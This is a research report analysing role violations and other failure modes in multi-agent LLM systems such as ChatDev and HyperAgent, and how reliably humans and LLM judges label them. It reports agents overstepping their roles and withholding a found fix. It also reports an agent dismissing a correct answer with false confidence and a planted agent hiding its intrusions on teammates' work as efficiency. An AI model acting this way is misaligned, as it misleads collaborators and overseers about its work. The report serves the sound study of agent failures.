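# Role violations in studies of why multi-agent LLM systems fail

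## What is an agent's role, and what counts as breaking it?

A large language model is a program that generates text in response to text. A developer can make it work as an agent by adding standing instructions, a record of the conversation so far and tools such as a code interpreter. The agent takes a step, reads the result and takes another step. In a multi-agent system, several agents, each with its own instructions, exchange messages to complete one task. Developers usually divide the task by role, so one agent might plan, another write code and another review it.

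In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) reported failure rates between 41% and 86.7% on seven open-source multi-agent systems. They also read traces, which are the full logs of individual runs, and sorted the failures into named modes. In one of these modes, an agent does not keep to its role. To count such cases, a researcher must first decide what the role was, and a job title like "reviewer" only partly defines it.

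### ChatDev, a company made of prompts

*Communicative Agents for Software Development* (Qian, Cong and colleagues, 2023) presented ChatDev, one of the seven systems, as a simulated software company. A user types a request, such as one for a simple board game, and the agents deliver code, a list of required packages and a manual. In the original experiments, every agent ran on the same model, a version of GPT-3.5. ChatDev gives each agent its role, such as chief executive officer (CEO) or programmer, through text that it puts before the conversation.

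These role texts resemble short job descriptions. They mostly describe what an agent can do, with very little about what it must leave to the others. The CEO is an active decision-maker on users' demands and policy. The chief product officer (CPO) is "responsible for all product-related matters", in the wording that *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) reprints, and the chief technology officer (CTO) makes the high-level technical decisions. The programmer can write software in a long list of languages. The reviewer can assess code, fix bugs and propose improvements, and the tester can design and run tests.

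Other limits come from the phase prompt. ChatDev divides the job into four phases (designing, coding, testing and documenting) and each phase into short chats between two agents, an instructor and an assistant. The instructor opens the chat by stating what the pair must decide or produce, and the assistant answers. The CEO and the CPO decide what form the product will take, and the CEO and the CTO choose a programming language. The CTO then has the programmer write the code, while an art designer works with the programmer on the interface. In testing, the programmer talks first with the reviewer and then with the tester. At the end, the CTO asks the programmer for the list of packages, and the CEO asks the CPO for the manual.

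The system's topology is the pattern of who speaks to whom, in what order, and who may end the work. It constrains the agents more than their role descriptions do. For example, the reviewer cannot overrule the CEO because the two never share a chat.

A phase prompt can also give agents authority. In the chat about the product's form, either agent may end the discussion by sending the decision with a fixed end marker, but only after both have given their opinions and agree. Qian and colleagues print a chat that goes as planned, in which one agent proposes a desktop application, the other agrees, and the end marker follows.

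An agent's role specification is the part of its instructions that states its duties, its limits and its authority over other agents. It is spread across more than one place and can change during a run. *Think-on-Process* (2024) notes that an agent's role in ChatDev may change with the phase. ChatDev also has two agents swap roles on purpose, in a technique that Qian and colleagues call thought instruction. The swap lets one agent ask which parts of the code are still missing. The two then switch back, and the instructor can give the programmer a more precise order. Whether an agent has broken its role by acting outside its usual job therefore depends on what its instructions allow at that moment.

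Three other systems come up repeatedly in studies of failure. MetaGPT also simulates a software company, but it is organised as an assembly line, and its prompts include operating procedures for each role. HyperAgent repairs bugs in existing code. Its Planner sends requests, with some background, to a Navigator that searches the code, an Editor that changes it and an Executor that runs tests. AG2, formerly AutoGen, is a toolkit for building agents and arranging their conversations. Cemri and colleagues studied its MathChat set-up, in which two agents work through mathematics problems and one of them can run Python.

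### A broad definition and a narrow one

Cemri and colleagues developed the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) from a close reading of about 150 traces. It has 14 failure modes in three categories.

| Category | What it covers | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System design issues | Faults in architecture and conversation management, unclear or violated task specifications, poor definition of roles or poor adherence to them | 1.1 disobeying the task specification; 1.2 disobeying the role specification; 1.3 step repetition; 1.4 losing the conversation history; 1.5 being unaware of the termination conditions |
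| 2. Inter-agent misalignment | Ineffective communication, poor collaboration, conflicting behaviour, gradual derailment from the task | 2.1 conversation reset; 2.2 failure to ask for clarification; 2.3 task derailment; 2.4 withholding information; 2.5 ignoring another agent's input; 2.6 reasoning-action mismatch |
| 3. Task verification | Ending too early, missing checks, wrong checks | 3.1 premature termination; 3.2 no or incomplete verification; 3.3 incorrect verification |

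Mode 1.2 is a failure "to adhere to the defined responsibilities and constraints of an assigned role". This can lead to an agent "behaving like another", but the definition does not require that. An agent can therefore commit this failure by neglecting a duty, breaking a constraint, or taking over another agent's job. In this report, all three count as role violations.

MAST lists role violations as mode 1.2, under system design, so the figure for category 2, "inter-agent misalignment", does not include them, even when agents get in each other's way. Cemri and colleagues grant that disobeying a role may look like a model's failure to follow instructions. They list the model's limits as one possible cause, along with badly designed roles and workflows and vague user requests, but they built MAST around faults that better design might reduce. The category therefore reflects a view about causes,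 whereas a trace shows behavior, and the same behavior could come from a careless prompt or a weak model.

A narrower notion is role overstepping, in which an agent does work that belongs to another agent. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, credit the term to Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, and define it formally. Suppose a system has K roles, and role i has the instruction Iᵢ. Given the context x of a subtask, the agent in role i produces a trajectory

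τᵢ = LLM(x, Iᵢ),

that is, whatever the model generates from that context and that instruction. The agent oversteps if τᵢ contains behaviour that falls within the responsibilities described in another role's instruction, Iⱼ.

Yang and colleagues have a language model, GPT-4o, apply this definition. In their prompt, an agent may discuss another role's work, assess it or make suggestions about it, and oversteps only if it does that work itself. They instruct GPT-4o to mark a whole trajectory as containing a violation if it finds a single explicit instance, and to disregard whether the output was correct or complete.

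This definition leaves out much of what mode 1.2 covers. An agent that stops working, or that crosses a limit without doing another agent's task, has broken its role specification but has not overstepped. Overstepping also depends on what the other agents' prompts say. If two role texts overlap, as those of ChatDev's reviewer and programmer do over fixing bugs, the formal definition would count an agent as overstepping even when its own role text permits what it did. The prompt for GPT-4o addresses this by adding that the agent must have left its own boundary, but the difficulty is then deciding where that boundary is.

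### Four traces

Cemri and colleagues illustrate mode 1.2 with cases they observed in ChatDev, where the CPO ended a discussion with the CEO without the CEO's agreement and before the two had fully dealt with the task's constraints.

It is tempting to read it as insubordination, but the original prompts do not support that. The CEO's role text describes a leader and decision-maker, and gives the CEO no exclusive right to end a chat. That right appears only in the prompt that Cemri and colleagues wrote afterwards as a remedy, which grants the CEO authority to "make final decisions and terminate conversations when appropriate". In the original system either agent could send the end marker. What the CPO violated, if the chat carried the wording of 2023, was the condition that both agree first, and that condition stood in a phase prompt. The CPO's own role text points, if anything, the other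 way, since it makes the agent responsible for everything to do with the product. (Cemri and colleagues print the old and new prompts for five ChatDev roles, and the CPO's is not among them.)

Mode 3.1, premature termination, fits this case equally well because it covers ending a dialogue before the agents have exchanged the information they need. Mode 2.5 would also fit if the CPO had ignored a point the CEO raised, but Cemri and colleagues mention no such exchange.

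HyperAgent was working on a bug that blocked input to on-screen controls in matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The Navigator's internal reasoning included a workaround, with sample code, that updates the slider's value and then redraws the figure. Its message to the Planner contained only the existing code for two of the controls. Cemri and colleagues assign mode 1.2 because nobody had required a solution, and they also assign mode 2.4, information withholding.

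The Navigator's role is to find code, while the Planner plans the repair and the Editor makes it. But the two labels conflict. The Navigator had something to withhold only because it went beyond searching, and passing the workaround on would have taken it further outside its role but quite possibly helped. If anything in this exchange did damage, it was probably that the Navigator kept the workaround to itself, not that it came up with one unasked.

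The Navigator's behavior is a borderline case of overstepping in the sense of Yang and colleagues. Under their rule, suggesting a change would be harmless, but writing the replacement code might not be. The same trace also contains a fault that neither label covers, which looks like mode 3.3, incorrect verification. The Executor stated that its test output was just an example, but the Planner thanked it for running the test and continued as if the tests had passed.

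A second HyperAgent trace is very similar to this one. The bug was in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and the Navigator again worked out a full repair, which was to catch an error and print a short message instead of a long technical one. Again it sent the Planner only file names and pieces of code. Cemri and colleagues give this trace as an example of mode 2.6, a mismatch between reasoning and action, and attach no role label. Under the written definitions, either trace could receive all three labels, so whether a run counts as a role violation can depend on which aspect of it stood out to the annotator.

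In another matplotlib case, the agents could not reproduce the reported error and moved on to unrelated steps in search of something to edit. The Planner then asked the Editor to prepare a reply to the user with an explanation, advice to upgrade the library and a suggestion to draw points instead of lines. Finally, the Planner decided to wait for the user's response, although this was a benchmark run and no user would respond.

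The Planner is supposed to keep directing the other agents until the bug is fixed, and it failed to do so. It did not do another agent's work, so its waiting does not meet the narrower definition. Asking the Editor for a letter was an odd use of that agent, but the Planner gave the order. Cemri and colleagues label the trace with modes 1.2, 1.3 (step repetition) and 2.1 (conversation reset). Modes 2.3 (task derailment) and 3.1 (premature termination) would also be easy to defend.

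In this run, too, the Navigator came up with a solution and did not report it. The labels apply to the whole trace rather than to a particular agent, so mode 1.2 may refer to the Planner's waiting, the Navigator's unreported solution, or both.

Yang and colleagues ran ChatDev on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and asked it to build a program that presents facts about cultures. The reviewer's instructions at this stage were to give the most important comment on the code and suggest revisions. It correctly observed that the code provided no cultural facts, but then wrote an updated version of the program, which is the programmer's job.

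This is the plainest case of overstepping in the four traces, and mode 1.2 fits it too. Mode 1.1, disobeying the task specification, would also fit if the phase prompt counts as the reviewer's task. But the reviewer had some justification, because ChatDev's original role text lists fixing bugs among the things a reviewer can do. The phase prompt limits the reviewer to one comment and instructions on how to fix the problem, and a separate message then tells the programmer to make the change. When Cemri and colleagues rewrote the role prompts, they described the reviewer's work as identifying issues and suggesting improvements, and removed the phrase about fixing bugs.

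Yang and colleagues found that in ChatDev the CEO, the CPO and the reviewer did most of the overstepping, while the CTO, the programmer and the tester rarely overstepped. This pattern can't be explained only by agents whose job is to talk about the product slipping into making it, because the CTO also directs others.

### Different ways to break a role

The four traces show more than one kind of fault. The reviewer overstepped its role by doing work that its instructions left to the programmer. It also did its own job, writing the required comment above the code.

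An agent can overstep its role without neglecting any of its own duties. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (2026) describes a simulated kitchen in which the researchers gave one agent hidden rules. The agent must keep doing its own job and, after each step, add a step from a teammate's job whenever possible, so the agent in charge of slicing also loads the pot or serves. If a teammate objects, the agent presents the intrusion as efficiency. A check on whether each agent has completed its duties would miss this violation. To notice it, an observer has to compare who is performing which step across the team.

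The waiting Planner, by contrast, neglected a duty without taking over another agent's work. A count of overstepping excludes such cases by definition, but a count of mode 1.2 should include them.

The CPO misused its authority to end a chat by doing so without meeting the required condition. This kind of fault is hard to place under either of the two definitions. The original prompts let both agents close a chat, so the CPO took nothing that belonged to the CEO alone. Once the CEO's prompt reserves the final decision for the CEO, the same message from the CPO intrudes on the CEO's responsibilities and arguably counts as overstepping, even though the CPO's conduct is unchanged.

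Role drift is an agent's gradual departure from its role over the course of a conversation. It may end in overstepping, in neglect, or in what researchers call echoing, where the agent mirrors its partner. None of the four traces establishes drift. The reviewer's slip happened inside a single response, and Cemri and colleagues report only that the CPO's ending came too early, not how its earlier messages compared. To show drift, one would need to see the same agent keep to its role in early turns and depart from it later. A mode 1.2 label cannot show this because it records only that a violation occurred somewhere in the trace, not when.

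## How were failing runs labelled, and how far can the role label be trusted?

In Cemri and colleagues' study, people read traces to work out the 14 failure modes, and a language model then applied the finished list to 1,642 traces. The labels in the main released dataset come from the model. How far the label for mode 1.2 can be trusted therefore depends on whether people can agree on when an agent has disobeyed its role, and whether the model flags the runs that they would flag.

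### Building the list by hand

The list is based on about 150 traces from five of the seven systems, analysed by six annotators. They began with open coding, a social science method that starts without a list of categories. An annotator reads a trace, writes a short description of each fault and compares it with the descriptions already collected. The annotator then groups similar faults under one name and adds a new entry for any fault that doesn't fit. So Mode 1.2 is on the list because annotators saw agents depart from their roles in real runs. But open coding doesn't ensure that a second reader would draw the boundaries between modes in the same places.

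To test that, annotators labelled the same five traces independently and compared the results, and they did this for three rounds. Cemri and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of decisions on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned the same number of labels at random. Suppose two annotators each flag 10 of 100 traces for a role violation. If they flagged traces at random, they would agree on about 82, including 81 that neither flagged. If they actually agree on 91, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

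The first round gave a poor κ of 0.24. The annotators discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions, and the next two rounds gave 0.92 and 0.84. The abstract's figure of 0.88 equals the mean of those two. Leaving out the first round is fair, since its definitions differ from the ones Cemri and colleagues published. But people who have discussed cases together come to share conventions that may not be in the written definitions, so agreement could well be lower for a newcomer who has only the text.

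Low initial agreement seems normal in this kind of work. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), which builds another taxonomy from published studies and GitHub reports, gives an initial κ of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. It attributes this largely to ambiguous boundary cases and inconsistent readings of the finer failure types.

A bigger problem for mode 1.2 is that the annotators compared so few traces. With five traces and 14 modes, each annotator made 70 decisions, but only five of those concerned roles. If one run in ten contained a role violation, a round of five traces would have a 59% chance of containing none. At one run in fifty, the chance would be 90%. Annotators could therefore reach a very high κ across all modes without having to agree on a single role violation.

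The released human labels cannot be pooled to get a κ for role violations. They cover 19 traces from four rounds, with three annotators labelling each trace. According to the accompanying notes, the rounds used successive versions of the taxonomy, with 18, 17, 17 and 14 modes, and the codes are not comparable between rounds. A "1.2" from an early round may mean something different from a "1.2" in a later one.

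### Handing the work to a model

For the large dataset, Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 as an LLM annotator, prompting it to decide whether each failure mode was present in each trace. Measured against human labels, its accuracy was 94% and its κ was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that people had marked (recall), and people had marked 83.3% of the failures it flagged (precision).

The 1,642 traces cover seven systems, eight benchmarks and five models or model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude, Qwen and CodeLlama. Each trace has 14 entries. An entry is 1 for present, 0 for absent, and empty if no label is available.

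A percentage "of MAST traces" can have at least three different denominators, because not everyone uses the same set. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* offers a copy with 1,242 traces. It lists only runs on GPT-4o and Claude, so the 400 missing from the full set are probably runs on the other models. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran their own diagnostic tool on what they describe as all 1,022 MAST trajectories.

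The flags are also spread very unevenly. In the first ten ChatDev runs of the dataset, o1 assigned 15 flags among the first twelve modes, and nine of those belong to a single run. Five of the ten runs have none. One messy trace can therefore contribute as much to a count of labels as several ordinary failures, and if o1 tends to over-flag messy traces, its mistakes will bunch up in the same way. (None of the ten runs has a flag for mode 1.2.)

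### What average error rates mean for a rare mode

The published figures allow a rough calculation of how often o1 raises a false alarm. Call each pairing of a trace and a mode a cell, and let p be the share of cells in which people marked a failure. The model finds 0.77p and misses 0.23p. With a precision of 0.833, every correct flag comes with about 0.2 false ones, so false flags make up 0.154p of all cells. An accuracy of 94% leaves 6% for both kinds of error:

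0.23p + 0.154p = 0.06, so p ≈ 0.156.

People thus marked a failure in about 16% of cells. False flags make up 2.4% of all cells. Dividing that by the 84.4% of cells without a failure gives a false-positive rate of about 2.9%. These numbers also reproduce the published κ of 0.77, so the four figures are at least consistent with one another.

The 94% now looks less impressive. A model that never flagged anything would score about 84%, because most cells are empty.

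Suppose these average error rates hold for a mode that is present in 2% of traces. Out of 1,000 traces, 20 contain the mode, and the model finds about 15 of them. It also wrongly flags about 28 of the other 980. Only a little over a third of its flags are correct, and its count is more than twice the true one. The table repeats the calculation for more common modes.

| Traces that contain the mode | Traces the model would flag | Flags that are correct |
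|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.3% | 35.5% |
| 5% | 6.6% | 58.7% |
| 10% | 10.3% | 75.0% |
| 30% | 25.1% | 92.0% |
| 50% | 39.9% | 96.4% |

Under these assumptions, the model would overcount any mode present in fewer than about 11% of traces and undercount the more common ones, making their frequencies look more alike than they are. This error would not show up in accuracy, which would rise to almost 97% for the 2% mode, while κ would fall to 0.47.

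The assumption that error rates are equal across modes is probably false. Step repetition is visible in the trace itself, but to judge mode 1.2, the model has to find the role text, work out which limits applied in that phase and compare them with what the agent did. That might make it miss more violations or flag more harmless behaviour, and I see no way to tell which from the aggregate figures.

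False flags cannot outnumber flags, which limits the false-positive rate for rarely flagged modes. If o1 flags a mode in only 1% of traces, its false-positive rate for that mode must be about 1% or less, well below the average of 2.9%. The 35.5% figure therefore shows how little the average guarantees about any one mode, and is not an estimate for mode 1.2.

### Is there a check on mode 1.2 itself?

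Cemri and colleagues report agreement for all modes combined, but not for mode 1.2 alone. Their human labels would be too few to provide a useful figure for it. Even if all 19 traces had been labelled with the final 14 modes, there would be 266 yes-or-no labels, about 42 of them positive, or an average of three per mode. With three positive cases, recall for a mode can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1.

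Studies that do report agreement by category find large differences. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), on the cost of coordination in multi-agent systems, had four experts and an automated judge label transcripts on four dimensions. The judge's κ with the experts' majority vote ranged from 0.51 to 0.73. On the dimension for invented values, the judge reached 0.71 with the majority, but agreement among the experts was only 0.40. The paper's explanation is that a majority vote smooths out differences in where each expert sets the threshold. A judge's high agreement with settled human labels can therefore hide disagreement among the people who made them, and this might be true of role violations too.

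*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which collects and standardises tests for agents, comes closer to the check that mode 1.2 needs. Human annotators applied the failure definitions in two rounds, and the study reports κ for each definition. It then calibrated its automated judge on the 12 definitions deemed trustworthy. The judge must cite a passage for every failure it flags, and can flag at most three per run. Asking a separate yes-or-no question for each failure did worse than a single prompt with all 12 definitions, and took twelve times as many calls. So a judge that looks only for role violations, like Yang and colleagues' GPT-4o prompt, is not necessarily more reliable than one that weighs them against other faults.

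The MAST dataset also has no second model's labels to compare with o1's, so it can't show how much the choice of model matters. In *BenchTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents reflect on their failures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the same episodes. Even for failures that both models marked as central and located in largely the same steps, their agreement on the name of the failure ranged from κ = 0.23 to 0.64 across six tasks. *BenchTrace* attributes the lowest values to more complex lists of failure modes, and has human experts resolve the conflicts.

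Labellers can agree well once the definitions have settled. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, a human and a language model eventually reached a κ of 0.72 when naming failures in published studies and 0.81 when naming those in GitHub reports. The paper treats these values as auxiliary evidence, not as agreement between people. For a purely human check, a second annotator with 14 years of experience in computer science labelled a sample without seeing the earlier labels.

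### Choosing one label or several

MAST allows any number of modes per trace. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult stronger models, keeps all 14 modes but adds one primary mode for each failed run. It reports 87.5% exact agreement on the primary label and cites MAST's accuracy of 94% and κ of 0.77 for reference. These figures are hard to compare because choosing the same mode out of 14 is harder than agreeing that most modes are absent, while the 87.5%, unlike κ, is not corrected for chance. A count of primary labels also omits role violations that were real but secondary.

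Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, used both kinds of label with a much shorter list. They ran AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One on 200 web tasks, which produced 536 failed runs, and had people label every one. Their four categories come from MAST's more common modes:

- violating a constraint of the task (mode 1.1)
- repeating steps or making no progress (modes 1.3 and 1.5)
- leaving a problem in the run unresolved (modes 2.2 and 2.3, extended to cover execution and context failures)
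- a mismatch between plan, action and outcome (mode 2.6)

This scheme has no category for role violations (mode 1.2), so one is recorded only if the same behaviour also fits one of the four categories. HyperAgent's Planner, which waited for a user who did not exist, would probably count as stalled or unresolved, but the ChatDev reviewer that rewrote the program might not be recorded at all.

Three annotators labelled each run independently. Each listed all the categories that applied, picked a primary one and marked the earliest step at which the error could have been acted on. A fourth annotator then read the whole trace and the three proposals and made the final decision, and could overrule a majority. The fourth annotator added 123 category labels that none of the three had proposed and removed 69 others, including 16 that all three had assigned.

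Luan and colleagues measured agreement among three annotators with Fleiss' κ, which extends Cohen's κ to larger groups. It was 0.62 for the primary category and about 0.7 for the presence of individual categories, except for repetition and stalled progress, where it was only 0.37. Repetition is hard to label because annotators have to decide when a retry stops being reasonable, and Luan and colleagues added a special rule for that. Role violations pose a similar problem, since an annotator must decide when commenting on another agent's work turns into doing it.

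The κ of 0.62 is puzzling because pairs of annotators chose the same primary category 89.9% of the time. With that much agreement, κ would be as low as 0.62 only if about 85% of their choices fell in a single category, which would make chance agreement high. In the final data, the largest primary category has 38%. The final labels should be close to the annotators' choices, since the fourth annotator adopted one of the three proposals in full in all but 100 cases. With the final distribution, 89.9% agreement would give a κ of about 0.86. One of the published numbers is probably wrong, though the values for individual categories do not have this problem.

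Even a correct label describes only one run, which may not be typical of the system. When Luan and colleagues simply reran the failed tasks with the model's randomness setting at zero, only 68% of the reruns reproduced the failure.

### Labelling only the step that sank the run

Barke and colleagues ask more narrowly at which step a failed run became unrecoverable, and why. Their tool for diagnosing such runs is called AgentRx, and their benchmark contains 170 failed runs by single agents and teams. In the three settings from which they built their taxonomy, annotators first marked every failure in a run, including those from which the agents later recovered. They then labelled the run with the category of the first failure from which the agents did not recover.

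Annotators found 295 failures in 44 runs of Magentic-One, but only 44 of these, one per run, were used as labels. If an agent does another agent's work, that act becomes the label only if the run could not recover after it. This rule is sensible for someone who wants to fix the run, but it will miss most role violations that do no lasting damage.

AgentRx also has no category for roles. The nearest of its nine is a failure to follow instructions or the agreed plan, which includes unplanned actions that break the limits set by an orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. This category would cover both a reviewer that rewrote code and a single agent that ignored a shop's returns policy. Barke and colleagues found that their automated judge used it as a catch-all when given only a checklist of definitions. When they also gave the judge evidence of specific rule violations, it assigned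 some of those failures to other causes. A broad category about disobedience can evidently include many kinds of fault, and mode 1.2 is fairly broad too.

Human annotators agreed closely, with a mean κ of 0.89 over three pairs of annotators on 30 runs. Those runs came from the three settings used to develop the taxonomy, not from MAST. The benchmark also includes 35 MAST traces, in a group of 45 that annotators labelled only after the categories were fixed. On that group, a GPT-5 judge matched the human annotators' category 47% of the time, and 59% when it was also given AgentRx's checklist and evidence of violations.

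That is far below o1's 94%, but the gap doesn't show that the newer model is worse, because the GPT-5 judge had to choose the one correct category for each run and got no credit for recognising that the others were absent. I think the lower figure is the better guide to how often an automated diagnosis of a single run is right.

### Letting each system have its own list

A fixed list of failure codes is particularly weak on roles, because nobody can describe what a coordinator gets wrong without knowing what that system's coordinator is supposed to do. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaMAST, which generates a new taxonomy from each system's traces. Language models propose the failure codes, remove duplicates and check that the traces support them. The codes fall under three headings: system-wide faults, role-specific faults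 and faults specific to the subject matter.

To create role codes, AdaMAST first extracts the agents' names and infers each one's role from its behaviour. It found 13 role codes in a competitive-programming system with solvers, reviewers and classifiers, and 16 in traces from a benchmark of command-line tasks. It found none in a mathematics system that has only a solver and a verifier, because it did not treat these as distinct roles.

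A role-specific fault in AdaMAST is not necessarily a role violation. For example, one code covers a coordinator that does its own job badly by combining conflicting answers poorly. In some single-agent systems, the "roles" are phases of work such as planning and editing. During one long experiment on olympiad problems, role-specific codes rose from 39.8% to 46.9% of all the codes the judge assigned, but this does not mean that agents left their roles in almost half of cases.

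Before AdaMAST accepts a taxonomy, four language models apply it to traces that were not used to write the codes. They label five traces per round, discuss their disagreements, and must reach a mean κ of at least 0.75. If they fall short, AdaMAST merges, adds or redefines codes and tries again, for up to five rounds. The procedure resembles the rounds behind MAST, but with models in place of people. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues say that passing this test shows only that models can apply the codes consistently, so all four could still agree on a wrong label.

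They therefore compared AdaMAST with human judgement on TRAIL, a set of 117 traces that four software engineers had labelled using 20 handmade categories. The same panel of models agreed more closely with the engineers when it used AdaMAST's codes (κ = 0.68) than when it used the engineers' own categories (κ = 0.52). This is striking because the engineers had used those categories to label the traces.

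However, both the comparison and the test with the 0.75 threshold used broad failure areas, and a panel can do well at that level and still disagree about which role code applies. Counts of role faults also can't be compared directly between systems that have separate lists of codes, because across six subject areas, two taxonomies shared on average only 14% of the codes that appeared in either.

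## How common are role violations beside other causes of failure?

Role violations (mode 1.2) are among the rarest failures in the MAST data. In the current version of their paper, Cemri and colleagues report a share of 1.5% for them, the thirteenth largest of the 14 modes. The share for step repetition, the most common mode, is about ten times as large. The table ranks the modes by current share and includes the figures from the paper's second version.

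| Failure mode | Current version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 Step repetition | 15.7% | 17.14% |
| 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | 13.2% | 13.98% |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% | 9.82% |
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | 11.8% | 10.98% |
| 3.3 Incorrect verification | 9.1% | 6.66% |
| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | 6.82% |
| 2.3 Task derailment | 7.4% | 7.15% |
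| 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | 6.8% | 11.65% |
| 3.1 Premature termination | 6.2% | 7.82% |
| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | 2.8% | 3.33% |
| 2.1 Conversation reset | 2.2% | 2.33% |
| 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | 1.9% | 0.17% |
| 1.2 Disobey role specification | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2.4 Information withholding | 0.85% | 1.66% |

Each column adds up to 100%, apart from rounding, so these are label shares. A label share is the fraction of all assigned failure labels that belong to one mode. The run rate is the fraction of runs in which the mode occurs at least once. It is usually higher, because one run can have several labels:

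run rate = label share × average number of labels per run

From the figures Cemri and colleagues report for AG2 running on GPT-4o, the average number of failure labels per run works out to about 2.2 on grade-school mathematics, 2.7 on multiple-choice exam questions and 3.1 on olympiad problems. If the whole dataset is similar, role violations, which make up 1.5% of labels, occur in between 3.3% and 4.6% of runs, and step repetition occurs in 35% to 48%.

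The run rate also has a lower limit of 3.8%, because the 400 runs on open models alone have 62 role labels and the full dataset has 1,642 runs. A reasonable guess for the whole dataset is therefore 4% or 5%. That is still low, but it is a more suitable figure than 1.5% for comparing MAST with a study that counts runs.

### Six role violations, then three

In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Cemri and colleagues reported 1.57% for role violations, based on 151 traces from five systems. That is almost the same as the figure in the current version. But the figure was only 0.5% in the second version, which used more than 200 traces from seven systems.

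Both percentages are based on very few cases. The shares in the first version are all consistent with a total of 382 labels, and those in the second with a total of 601, which gives six role violations in the first version and three in the second. The number halved while the collection grew by at least a third, so the researchers can't simply have added new traces and kept all the old labels.

Chance or a few judgement calls could explain a difference of this size. If role violations had the same true share in two separate collections, the first would have six or more of the nine cases about 9% of the time. Cemri and colleagues' examples include two HyperAgent traces with the role label, and in one the Navigator had only thought of a repair that nobody asked for. If that trace belongs to the second collection, removing its role label would lower that collection's share from 0.5% to 0.33%.

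In the second version, Cemri and colleagues describe disobeying the task and disobeying the role as "two commonly observed failure modes", even though disobeying the task had 66 labels and disobeying the role had only three.

Role violations then rose from 0.5% to 1.5% in the current version, most likely because it includes many more runs on weaker models. Among other modes, failure to ask for clarification fell from 11.65% to 6.8%, while ignoring another agent's input, which was labeled only once in the second version, rose to 1.9%. The verification category as a whole fell from 31.4% in the first version to 21.3% in the second, then rose to 23.5% in the current one.

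Such shifts are to be expected because the systems fail in different ways. HyperAgent often repeats steps and checks its results wrongly. OpenManus, an open-source team of general-purpose agents added in the second version, also repeats steps. In AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps where a supervisor directs one agent per app, runs tend to end too early. Cemri and colleagues warn that the systems worked on different tasks, so their counts are not directly comparable. The pooled shares need the same caution because they depend on this particular mix of systems, models and tasks. Adding a few hundred runs of a repetitive system would make role violations look rarer even if no agent behaved differently.

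### Where the figure of 79% comes from

Articles for developers often claim that 79% of multi-agent failures are "specification and coordination" problems. The number matches the second version of the MAST paper, where a category called "specification issues" had 41.77% of the labels and inter-agent misalignment had 36.94%, for a total of 78.71%. The same total is 68.6% in the first version and about 76.5% in the current one.

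Almost none of the 79% consists of role violations. The two categories had 473 labels between them, and these were the largest groups:

- 103 for step repetition
- 84 for reasoning-action mismatch
- 70 for failure to ask for clarification
- 66 for disobeying the task specification
- 59 for being unaware of termination conditions

Role violations had three, or 0.6% of the 473. With the current shares, they would make up about 2% of the two categories.

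In the "specification" category, only modes 1.1 and 1.2 are about disobeying a specification, and together they had 11.5% of all labels. The rest of the category consisted of agents repeating steps, losing track of the conversation or failing to notice that they should stop. Cemri and colleagues attributed the repetition to rigid turn-taking. The claim therefore doesn't show, as the word "specification" might suggest, that developers describe their agents' jobs badly or that better descriptions would prevent most failures. In the current version they call the category "system design issues", which describes its contents better.

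Repetition can also make these figures look better confirmed than they are. A paper from January 2026 presents percentages identical to MAST's as its own results. Neither that paper nor an article that cites the 79% counts as independent confirmation.

### How much of "inter-agent misalignment" needs a second agent?

The six modes of inter-agent misalignment account for about 32% of the current labels. Whether this means that a third of failures come from agents working badly together, and that role violations are a small extra problem, depends on how many of these faults require a team.

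Information withholding requires more than one agent, since an agent must have another to withhold information from. In one AppWorld run, a supervisor told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent read in the documentation that the username was a phone number, but tried the email address anyway. The login failed, and the phone agent asked for correct credentials without explaining what was wrong with the ones it had. After a few more attempts, the supervisor marked the task as failed.

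Ignoring another agent's input also requires at least two agents. Cemri and colleagues illustrate this failure with a problem about a painter who has finished five of 12 rooms, each of which takes seven hours. One agent answered that 14 hours of work remained. It then reviewed a second agent's solution, which correctly gave 49. During the review, the first agent also calculated 49, but it still accused the second of a calculation error, rated its own confidence at 10 out of 10, and gave 14 as its final answer.

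The case is less clear for failure to ask for clarification, because an agent working alone could also fail to ask its user. The paper's example does involve two agents. A Spotify agent asked for an access token to find the user's playlists, and the supervisor looked for one among the account passwords. One of the agents then used a password as the token.

A conversation reset is an unwarranted restart of the dialogue. In the HyperAgent run where the Planner ended up waiting for a user, both the Planner and the Navigator repeated an earlier message word for word. A single agent with a long record of its own steps could start over in the same way.

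Task derailment doesn't require multiple agents. In two of AG2's conversations about mathematics problems, a second agent was present, but the assistant made the mistake itself. In one problem, Courtney says that 48 people attended a concert, and Kelly says this overstates the audience by 20%, so that the true number was 40. The question was how many people attended according to Courtney, but the assistant answered 8, the difference between the two numbers. In the other problem, the assistant correctly worked out that a man had spent $4,500 on goats and cows, but then calculated how much money he had left and gave that as the answer.

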